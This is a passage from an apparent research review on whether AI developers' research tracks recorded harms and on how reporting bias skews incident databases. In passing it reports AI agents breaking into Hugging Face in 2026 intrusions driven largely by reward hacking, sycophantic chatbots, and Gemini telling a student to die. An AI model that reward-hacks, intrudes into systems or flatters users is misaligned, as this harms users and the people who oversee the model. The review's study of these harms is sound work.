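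The topic's share of harm rose by 15 percentage points and its share of research by 5, so responsiveness is 5 divided by 15, or about 0.33. The share of harm quadrupled while the share of research only doubled, even though the developer could truthfully announce that it had tripled its papers on the topic. The share of research grew less than the number of papers because the developer's total output also grew.

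In this example, the year of "after" papers starts nine months after the lawsuit. If the researcher had started counting on the day of the lawsuit, she might have found 3 relevant papers out of 50, or 6%, and a responsiveness of only 0.07. No delay is obviously correct, because a team can analyse existing chat records in a few months, but a trial that follows users for a year takes much longer. A long delay also leaves more time for other events to affect the result.

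A comparison group would help show how much of the developer's increase was a response to the lawsuit. Suppose the share of university papers about emotional dependence rose from 5% to 9% over the same period. Then only one percentage point of the developer's five-point increase would be unusual, and the other four might come from something that affected everyone, such as a new source of data. However, academics read the same news as company researchers, so subtracting the universities' increase could also remove part of the developer's response to the lawsuit.

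The paper counts for a single company are also small, so one extra paper among the 60 would raise responsiveness from 0.33 to 0.44. A convincing study would need to cover many topics and several developers.

### What can distort the measurement

Companies don't publish all of their research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found signs in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that several large institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and the fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and suggest that its growing role in developing the Gemini product also contributed. If a developer starts to study a harm more but publishes less about it, the calculation will show its research on that harm falling when it actually rose.

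More capable models can also increase harm and research at the same time, by attracting more users and giving researchers something new to study. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, may show an example of this. The number of new benchmarks rose by 307% in 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 and the model drew public attention. It then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025, although recorded incidents increased in both years.

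A famous model release seems to predict the output of this type of work better than the number of incidents does. The 2025 figure is the least certain because recent benchmarks may take time to appear in a catalogue.

Research can also increase the number of recorded incidents. Before researchers described sycophancy, a user whose chatbot agreed with everything might not have seen this as a fault. Once the behaviour had a name and a test, users could complain about it, journalists could write about it, and database editors could categorise the stories correctly. If research on the topic then continued to grow, it would look like a response to the incidents. Checking whether research or recorded incidents rose first would catch some of these cases, but it would not correct the other distortions in incident counts, which the next section covers.

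### What developers and universities published

Strauss and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of company and university research on these questions. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most papers came from OpenAlex, a public index of research. They added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly by reusing data that Delaney and colleagues had gathered.

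To find the safety papers, they first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust", which removed roughly half the collection. They then used one of OpenAI's smaller language models to pick out the papers about safety or reliability, which cut the number by about two-thirds, to 1,178. Companies had contributed to 383 of these and universities to 795. The definition of safety research covered the whole life of a product, including work on systems already in use, which Delaney and colleagues had left out.

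The language model also put each safety paper into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks and model traits after release
- ethics and bias
- agents and interactions between them
- interpretability
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The team divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper. Counted this way, the collection contained 1,527 corporate and 3,578 academic papers. About 16% of the corporate papers and 12% of the academic ones concerned safety or reliability.

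The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and work in both categories accelerated over the period. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Research on agent safety was rare, even though developers were already selling agents. Companies published far fewer generative AI papers than universities did, but their papers were more influential, with about 120,000 citations compared with about 79,000.

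Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for eight areas in which they thought deployed AI was especially risky. They searched all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. The last column of the table gives the share of each row's papers that they had also classified as safety research.

| Risk area | Some of the keywords | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Classified as safety |
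|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, health insurance, clinician | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, spam, phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behavioural | sycophancy, addictive, persuasion, reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 38% |
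| Commercial | advertisements, marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The rows add up to 220 academic and 70 corporate papers, but Strauss and colleagues give totals of 217 and 67, perhaps because of rounding or because a few papers match more than one area. Their best-known result, calculated from the lower totals, is that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers deal with high-risk uses. They concluded that corporate labs "severely neglect" the behavioural and business risks of deployed AI.

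These percentages are shares of all generative AI research, most of which is about making models work better, not shares of safety research. Applying the percentages in the last column to each row gives roughly 114 safety papers on high-risk uses, or about 16% of all the safety papers after adjusting for authorship. This rough estimate makes the neglect look less extreme than 4% does, but the table cannot be used to make a separate estimate for companies.

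Medical topics made up about 1.5% of the universities' papers and 0.6% of the companies', and the gap for misinformation was similar. But companies devoted 1.6% of their papers to hallucinations and coding errors, twice the universities' share. We would expect this from the commercial incentives Delaney and colleagues describe, because customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact.

The two groups were almost level, at about 0.4%, in the behavioural row, which is closest to the harms in the chatbot lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues found that none of these papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. So before March 2025, both academic and company research had this gap.

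### How far the conclusion holds

A search of titles and abstracts can miss relevant work. The behavioural keywords include no term for suicide, self-harm, loneliness or emotional dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied loneliness and emotional dependence, but its title contains none of the behavioural keywords. The medical search could also miss a paper about patients if the abstract didn't mention a hospital, clinician or health insurance.

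The search can also include too much. Any generative AI paper with "financial" in its abstract counts towards the finance row, but only 18% of those papers were about safety. The behavioural row combines sycophancy, which affects users, with reward hacking, which caused much of the agents' behaviour in the 2026 intrusions. Testing how research responded to sycophancy incidents or to the intrusions would require separating the two topics first.

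Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards. This is reasonable for a count of research, but the count would miss an evaluation that a company added in response to a harm. They also did not collect papers manually from Meta's website, and could not find abstracts for 92 papers.

In the same study, two AI models estimated how many of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with systems in real use, for example through user studies or live monitoring. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35% and were about the same for corporate and academic papers, which weakens the contrast between companies and universities. These figures are rough because both models left many papers unclassified.

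A more serious limit is that the collection ends in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic GPT-4o update and Adam Raine's death, and more than a year before agents broke into Hugging Face. The collection therefore can't show how developers responded to those events.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies had failed to respond to earlier evidence. For example, they wrote that Anthropic's report of criminals using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware had not led to proportionate research on safeguards after release. But the report was only weeks old when they wrote, and they did not compare research on those subjects before and after it. The study is therefore good evidence that developers published little about several kinds of real-world harm, but weak evidence about whether they respond to incidents. The most direct way to update it would be to repeat the search on papers published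 since March 2025, with better keywords for mental health and agents.

### Research in 2025

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) partly fills the gap left by the missing system cards. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched technical reports and system cards from 2022 to 2025 for seven series of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Developers discussed discrimination and hate speech from the start, and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years. The search found much less about addiction, loss of skills and other effects on users' minds. It counted any discussion of a topic, so it can't distinguish a passing warning from a serious test.

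A similar search of papers from leading AI conferences found that more than 2,000 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned cognitive or mental health. Two of those 10 were about addiction, and none was about losing skills through reliance on AI.

Ten papers is very few for a year when chatbots and mental health were constantly in the news. But conferences choose papers months in advance, so most of the 2025 papers must have begun before the Raine family sued in August. Chalkidis and Søgaard also did not search medical and psychology journals, where much mental health research appears. The 2026 and 2027 proceedings will be a fairer test of whether computer scientists took up the subject.

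Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the pattern, though they acknowledge that these rest heavily on their own perceptions. One is that harm to users' minds is harder to detect than a violent image. Another is that universities now tend to study whatever the AI industry is working on. If so, universities are a poor comparison group for measuring a company's response, because their research choices partly depend on the company's.

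Silva and Oduro cover the longest period, using language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Their share rose from 1.5% to 4.0% between 2023 and 2024 alone. Ethics papers, on subjects such as discrimination and privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025.

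This growth came mostly from work on models themselves. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Research on the catastrophes that developers often warn about was also rare. Only 28 of 2,182 papers covered dangerous-capability tests, biological risks, deceptive models or methods of controlling them, so a focus on disasters doesn't fully explain the lack of research on everyday harm.

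Silva and Oduro also recorded whether an abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence. About 10.6% of safety papers mentioned such harm in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25. The share barely changed while incident databases grew quickly. This is one of the few before-and-after figures available, but it does not separate developers' papers from the rest of the field's.

Silva and Oduro's definition of safety affects all these results. They limited it to aligning, understanding and securing highly capable systems, and generally classified social bias as ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched many of the same conferences with a broader definition and classified about 12% of papers in 2025 as safety research, nearly twice Silva and Oduro's figure. Under the narrower definition, a field can seem to ignore a harm when its research on that harm has been classified as something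 else.

### Model documentation compared with incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares risks and incidents using the same list of topics, as the first step of a responsiveness study requires. The risks are those that developers mention in model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. The paper compares them with the AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from academic and industry frameworks. The table shows the categories for which the paper reports shares for all three sources.

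| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The mismatch between company research and recorded harm is clearest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers overlook such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. A developer who uploads a model that generates realistic faces may not think about people using it to create fake identities.

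Developers mentioned discrimination and technical failures more often than these appeared in the incident record. But the two categories still made up about half of recorded incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems.

Overreliance's share of the researchers' frameworks was more than three times its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues describe this as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news, although it would count as an error under a simple measure of alignment. Later lawsuits over emotional dependence on chatbots lend some support to their view.

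The study provides little evidence about research at OpenAI or Anthropic, because it counts anyone who published a model on Hugging Face by July 2024 as a developer. About 85% of the model cards with a risk section had nothing substantive in it. A model card also lists only the risks its author thought worth mentioning, and writing one requires no research.

### Vulnerability policies

Many technology companies publish a policy that tells outside security researchers which faults they may report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for such policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% of the companies had no public way to report a fault, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

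They then compared the policies with academic work on AI security and with 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, taken from the AI Incident Database up to December 2024. They used old versions of the policies to find when companies had added AI faults. Public reports of AI incidents went back to 2012, and academics had been asking since 2006 whether machine learning could be secure. The first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in late 2018, and it excluded AI products from the bug bounty.

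The delay between published research and company policy varied by fault. Academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by questioning it repeatedly, in 2016. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first companies in the sample to explicitly accept reports of such attacks. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection. Researchers had shown by 2019 that carefully chosen text could manipulate a language model's output, and the software company Asana added prompt injection to its policy in 2020.

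Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about these problems. Many more accepted reports of technical faults, such as unauthorised access to data. Academics had a similar focus, with over half of the security papers covering technical attacks on models.

A missing topic does not prove that a company has neglected it. For example, OpenAI excluded misleading or harmful output from its bug bounty because solving such problems "usually requires significant research and a broader approach". A bounty works well for faults that an engineer can reproduce and repair. A model's tendency to invent facts does not fit that process, but it may still be a good research topic.

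Piao and colleagues caution that during the delay, a company may already have been accepting reports of AI faults under its general rules, or handling them through internal testing. The academic papers in their comparison came from four security conferences, which favour technical attacks over social harm. The comparison measures when companies invited outsiders to report a problem, not when their own researchers began to study it.

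### Filings to investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the before-and-after comparison needed to measure how companies respond to incidents. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must file descriptions of the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study matched 18,229 filings from 328 companies with incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. For 1,901 incidents, it included one filing from before the event and one from after.

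The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For each incident, they then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so afterwards.

| | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Disclosed only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed only before | 7 | 0.4% |
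| Never disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how incidents are matched to the risks described in company filings. Alphabet had already warned investors about the type of risk involved when Gemini told a student to die. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and neither the earlier filing nor the later one mentioned that type of harm.

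Few filings changed after an incident. When a company had not disclosed the type of risk beforehand, it did so afterwards in only 9% of cases. In 1% of all 1,901 cases, the company revised its existing warning to refer to the particular technology, product or harm involved.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as software errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to the news media. To test whether this could be a coincidence, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 29% of cases of harm to society in the shuffled data, compared with 1% in the real data. The same test would be useful in a study of research topics, because a company that publishes on many subjects will match some incidents by luck.

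Disclosure improved over time, with the share of incidents that had no matching disclosure falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies began to disclose many types of risk together after the launch of ChatGPT, and Allmendinger and colleagues think a shared shock explains this better than any single new rule. Companies seem to have changed their filings because AI had become important to their business, not in response to particular incidents. Research could follow the same pattern, with safety work increasing overall but little connection between particular incidents and particular studies.

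The sample excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Filings cover risks to investors, so a company can leave out a serious harm to the public if it expects no financial consequences.

This study and the one on vulnerability policies both show that companies often leave public documents unchanged after an incident, even when changing them would take little effort. Neither study measures research spending. A company can add a paragraph to a filing without funding any research, or spend heavily on a problem that its filings and policies never mention.

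### Comparisons from medicine

Medicine has better data on both harm and research. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied how companies responded after the press reported in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients radiation overdoses. They compared patents and new products for radiation-based diagnostic devices with those for devices the scare did not affect. After the publicity, companies developed more technology to reduce radiation risk.

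The comparison group makes this much stronger causal evidence than any available for AI. If general growth in medical technology had caused the increase, the other devices should have shown it too. The result makes it plausible that a publicised AI incident could also change what companies develop.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because radiation dose is measurable and hospitals had a reason to pay for a scanner that used less of it. Intrusions by AI agents share some of these features, but emotional dependence shares fewer. Patents and new products are also closer to safeguards than to general research. And there is no obvious comparison group of AI companies unaffected by the publicity about chatbots or agents.

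How closely research funding follows harm can depend on how harm is measured. *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) compared US government research funding for 29 conditions with several measures of the harm each caused. The number of people with a disease did not predict its funding. The number of deaths predicted it weakly, and a measure combining early death with years of disability predicted it much better.

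Government health research has different goals from company research, and its planners can use death records and medical surveys instead of news reports. But the choice of measure matters for AI too. Most of the comparisons above count incidents, so they give a chatbot user's death the same weight as an offensive picture. If developers give more attention to severe harms than to common ones, a simple count could make their research look unresponsive to harm when it is not.

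## How does reporting bias change which harms look urgent?

Incident databases record some kinds of harm far more often than others that are just as common. This reporting bias can make a problem look urgent because journalists often write about it, and can hide a problem that nobody has connected to AI. There is good evidence that the bias distorts the databases, but much less evidence that it has changed what any developer studies.

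### How a harm gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. **Detection.** Someone notices the harm.
2. **Attribution.** Someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. **Recording.** Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches a person who reports it, such as a journalist.
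5. **Capture.** The database picks up the report.
6. **Scope.** The event fits the database's definition of an incident.

The chances of passing each filter multiply, so a modest disadvantage at each one becomes a large disadvantage overall. The table uses invented numbers to compare two harms with 10,000 cases each. One is a chatbot that gives shocking answers to English-speaking users. The other is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. A credit case is half as likely as a chatbot case to pass each filter.

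| Filter | Chatbot cases: chance of passing | Chatbot cases left | Credit cases: chance of passing | Credit cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 8,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Attribution | 80% | 6,400 | 40% | 1,600 |
| Recording | 90% | 5,760 | 45% | 720 |
| Disclosure | 60% | 3,456 | 30% | 216 |
| Capture | 80% | 2,765 | 40% | 86 |
| Scope | 90% | 2,488 | 45% | 39 |

The chatbot and credit-scoring harms are equally common, but the database contains 64 times as many chatbot cases. A safety team that ranked problems by the number of entries would probably never look at credit scoring.

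Mengesha and colleagues use a similar credit-scoring model as an example of a harm that databases are likely to miss. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist reports the story, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern. The easiest harms to record are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with an outspoken English-speaking victim. Other harms may be known to some people but not made public, such as a terrorism-related incident that a government keeps secret for national security.

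Investment scams give some idea of how many real cases are missing from incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database (AIID) for Americans who lost money to scams involving deepfakes (AI-generated videos, images or voices that imitate real people). The search found 21 matching incidents for 2025. That year, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million.

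Even the FBI's figure is probably far too low. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. At that rate, 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims. The surveys are old, though, and some of the complaints may not have involved deepfakes.

We also can't directly compare 21 incidents with 92,000 victims, because one incident may cover a scam that cheated thousands of people. The language model's estimate of the number of people harmed in the 21 incidents ranged from 23 to 970,166. An incident count leaves out the number of victims, which a safety team would want to know.

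### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of recording**

Exposure is the amount of use through which a harm could occur, such as the number of conversations with a chatbot or miles driven by a car. The probability of recording is the chance that a harm passes all six filters. In this invented example, the incident count for a chatbot triples although each conversation becomes safer:

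| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of recording | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

A journalist could truthfully write that incidents had tripled, and the developer could truthfully reply that harm per conversation had halved, without either mentioning that the number of people hurt had risen by half. The three changes call for different responses. If harm per conversation had tripled, researchers would need to find out what had gone wrong with the model. Here, the safeguards may be working, and the extra harm comes from growth in use.

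Something similar seems to have happened with self-driving cars in the United States. Companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues found that the number of relevant reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 even though the total nearly doubled. The law required reports in both years, so a change in press interest is unlikely to explain these changes.

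The mileage is the weakest part of this calculation because the team had no complete figure for 2025 and extrapolated from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. In an earlier version of the paper, the team estimated that mileage had only doubled, which would mean the incident rate barely fell. The comparison also leaves out crashes the cars prevented by replacing human drivers.

Nobody has a measure of overall AI use as good as miles driven is for cars. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflected greater media scrutiny of AI.

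An OECD presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, compared incidents with all the AI-related events that the organisation's monitor detects in the news. The number of incidents rose, but their share of those events stayed stable. This would happen if journalists were simply writing more about AI and so reporting more incidents. It would also happen if use, harm and press coverage were all growing at about the same rate, so the stable share does not rule out an increase in harm.

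### How press attention moves

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes gain share of coverage, some lose it, and others attract attention intermittently.

These patterns cannot show how the number of harms changed, because the analysis covers only what the media reported. Shares of coverage can also mislead. If coverage of all AI incidents doubles while stories about one theme rise by half, that theme's share falls by a quarter even though it has more stories than before. A team that follows shares could conclude that the problem is shrinking.

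*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), published on the AI Incident Database's blog, used software to group the database's news reports by subject. In 2015 and 2016, many reports concerned robots, self-driving cars, and racist or sexist search results. By 2019, coverage of robot accidents had fallen sharply, while journalists were writing more about systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, journalists turned to generative AI.

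Part of this shift probably reflected a real change in how machine learning was used. Chen and colleagues suggest that journalists wrote more about social effects because more companies and governments were using the technology. Their analysis, a student project without peer review, shows that attention moved. But it did not compare the news with an independent count of robot injuries, so it does not show how far attention moved away from harms that were still happening.

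Chen and colleagues also found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attributed to a limit on data collection rather than a real fall in incidents. Booth's growth rates start from that year, so they may be too high unless the editors have since filled the gap.

Booth also used MIT's AI Incident Tracker to compare kinds of harm. Reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of harmful relationships between people and chatbots rose. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. These trends may reflect changes in actual harm, in press interest, or both. For example, discrimination could be as common as before but no longer seem new enough for journalists to cover.

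### Slow, private and non-English harms

News is about events, so it covers sudden harms better than gradual ones. Simon Mylius, who built the MIT tracker, told Booth that the loss of privacy or rights may look minor in a single incident but adds up to significant harm. This expert judgement is hard to test because incident counts don't measure harm that happens without a distinct event.

Harm to workers is often gradual too. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how two databases represented it. A search of the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) for events affecting workers in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024 returned 600 events, based on 6,744 news reports. AIM labelled 35% of these events as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents.

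The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The searches found about 126 incidents, but only 57 concerned harms or risks to workers from workplace AI. "Scheduling" found six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" found 33, 11 of them relevant. A researcher who relied on one keyword would either miss most of the cases or have to discard many irrelevant ones.

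Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set, while AIM's set included future threats and events affecting the workers who build AI systems, so the difference between 600 and 57 does not measure how much labour harm the AIID misses. Events affecting workers in AIM tended to concentrate in the arts and entertainment, which is a better clue to reporting bias. The Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage, and Ledford thinks AIM probably overrepresents that industry. A warehouse worker exhausted by an automated schedule is less likely to make the news. However, the study had no independent measure of harm in each industry, so it could not calculate the size of the bias.

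Companies can also keep harm private. Mengesha and colleagues looked at security incidents at large financial firms, using data collected by the telecoms company Verizon. In the year to October 2025, about 96% of the recorded incidents were confirmed data breaches, compared with about 34% among financial firms of all sizes. It is unlikely that nearly every attack on a large bank succeeds. Mengesha and colleagues think large firms deal with less serious incidents internally, so Verizon's sources never hear of them. The data cover all kinds of attack, but attacks that use AI presumably go unreported in the same way.

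Language affects the capture filter in particular. By 2026, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, about 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the database's correspondence that most contributors send in articles they happen to come across. Some search for incidents and use translation software, but a database that depends on a small group's reading habits will probably miss a lot of local news.

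The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledged this problem in a review of recent incidents. Scammers often impersonate a person or institution that people in one country trust, so the best reporting may be in the local language. The editors also noted that deepfake scams were prominent among the incidents they added because they were prominent in the press. Neither source estimates how many non-English incidents are missing, so there is better evidence that this bias exists than of how large it is.

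Attribution affects which company looks responsible as well as which harms look common. Booth reported that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton gave the example of scams on Facebook or Instagram. The press names Meta, which owns both platforms, but often cannot identify the tool the scammers used. No particular developer then comes under pressure to respond, as with the fake nude images at the New Jersey school.

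Uneven coverage may still contain useful information. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political position. It argues that news can add social context to risk assessments that focus too much on the technology. A developer could reasonably use coverage to learn what people in a country worry about, as long as it does not treat the number of stories as a count of harms.

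### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for using incident records without treating the raw count as a measure of danger. The method starts with a question that specifies who or what could be at risk, how they are exposed, what counts as a case, and the period. For self-driving cars, they asked how many incidents involving injury or property damage occurred per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

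The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods, using official figures such as crash filings if they exist. If not, an incident database supplies a minimum, because the true number of harms should be at least as high as the number recorded. Broader statistics can supply a maximum. For example, deepfake investment scams cannot have caused more losses than all investment scams combined. If the minimum and maximum both rise, the analyst can conclude that harm has risen. If they move in different directions, experts have to judge the trend.

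Exposure is harder to estimate because incident databases don't provide a minimum figure for it. Analysts have to combine indirect evidence, such as surveys of how many people use chatbots.

Comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure shows whether harm per unit of exposure is rising or falling. The method then assigns the problem to one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
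|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising | Investigate the causes urgently, expand monitoring and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady | Keep monitoring, since existing safeguards may be working |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady | Protect the people still exposed and find out why they are worse off |
| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling | Continue what is being done |

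Knowing whether exposure is growing or each use is becoming more dangerous could help a developer decide whether a problem needs research. If most of the harm comes from growing exposure, limiting access or deployment may help more than another study of the model. If each use is becoming more dangerous, researchers have a stronger reason to study how the harm occurs.

The current version of the method also estimates how likely each trajectory is. The analyst enters four best estimates, for harm and exposure in each period, with a margin of error for each. A margin of 1.5, for example, means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. A computer draws many random combinations within these margins and assigns each to a trajectory.

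The software then reduces its confidence if the direction of a trend varies between draws. For example, if exposure rises in 90% of draws and falls in 10%, the confidence is the difference, 0.8. If harm per use rises in 80% and falls in 20%, the confidence is 0.6. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.48, so the four trajectories share 48% of the probability and the other 52% goes to "unclassifiable".

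For self-driving cars, the result was 91% mitigating, about 2% escalating and 7% unclassifiable. The team only roughly estimated the margins of error these percentages depend on, so they are less exact than they look.

### When the method declines to answer

An analyst using the method should give no answer if the data are too weak. The search software returns no answer if it finds fewer than three full matches in either period. The analyst also gives no answer if experts cannot agree, or if the highest value in their plausible range is more than 100 times the lowest. A problem is also unclassifiable if nobody can tell whether harm or exposure is growing faster.

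Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify three of their own examples, including wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. They found a few documented cases each year but no complete record of how often state and local police used the technology.

Reporting bias can also affect how urgent data breaches after AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms look. Verizon's count of breaches of all kinds at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while its count for the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. Verizon's data sources change from year to year, so the fall may have been noise.

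In the third example, deepfake investment scams, harm was probably growing. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. But reports from security companies suggested that attempted scams were growing at least as fast. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that harm per attempt was falling, perhaps because people were getting better at recognising scams, but they considered the evidence too weak to say the problem was being mitigated.

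The paper warns that officials could use an "unclassifiable" result as an excuse to do nothing, when it may mean that somebody needs to collect better data. The trajectories also don't rank problems by importance, since a receding problem can still hurt far more people than an escalating one.

### When comparing trends removes the bias

If reporting bias stays steady, we can measure how fast a harm is growing without knowing what share of cases the database misses. In the chatbot example, total harms rose from 1,000 to 1,500. If the database had recorded 2% of them in both years, its count would have risen from 20 to 30, which matches the true growth of 50%. It would have shown the same growth if it had recorded 20% in both years.

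The cancellation fails if the probability of recording an incident changes. In the example, that probability doubled, so the count tripled. A viral story, a new reporting law or a larger team of editors could have this effect. Mengesha and colleagues raised a related concern about their estimate that self-harm involving chatbots was escalating, because few people may have recognised such cases in 2024. They suggest checking Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a subject, for sudden changes in public attention. This can show when attention may have inflated the count, but not by how much.

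Comparing trends also works badly with very small counts, because one or two extra cases can look like a large increase. It cannot reveal a harm that never gets through the filters, since the count is zero in every period. Nor does it make levels comparable between harms, because the database can record one harm 64 times as often as another even when both recording rates are steady.

A change in how incidents are recorded can also mislead anyone measuring how closely a company's research follows harm. In the earlier example of a lawsuit over emotional dependence, the topic rose from 5% to 20% of incidents (60 of 300), while its share of research rose by 5 percentage points, for a responsiveness of 0.33.

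If the lawsuit tripled the chance that such cases would be recorded, then at the old recording rate the database would have contained 20 of them among 260 incidents, or about 7.7%. The topic's share of harm would have risen by only 2.7 percentage points, and the developer's responsiveness would have been about 1.9. The same company would appear to have responded too strongly, even though the actual harm and the company's research are the same in both calculations.

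### Has the bias changed what developers study?

Mengesha and colleagues warn that incident databases could lead developers and researchers to focus on what is reported rather than what is happening. This is plausible, but they do not describe a case in which reporting bias changed a developer's research.

The most relevant evidence comes from interviews with 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, held between January and April 2026. People in many sectors followed AI harms through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, so any bias in the news could easily affect their sense of what is urgent. However, some of those working on safety tests or modelling technical threats said that a model's capabilities and release schedule drove their priorities more than incident records did.

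Only one interviewee worked in the technology sector as the study defined it, so the interviews provide little evidence about research teams at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's published criteria for tracking severe risks are based mainly on possible catastrophes, so press coverage should have less influence on that part of its work.

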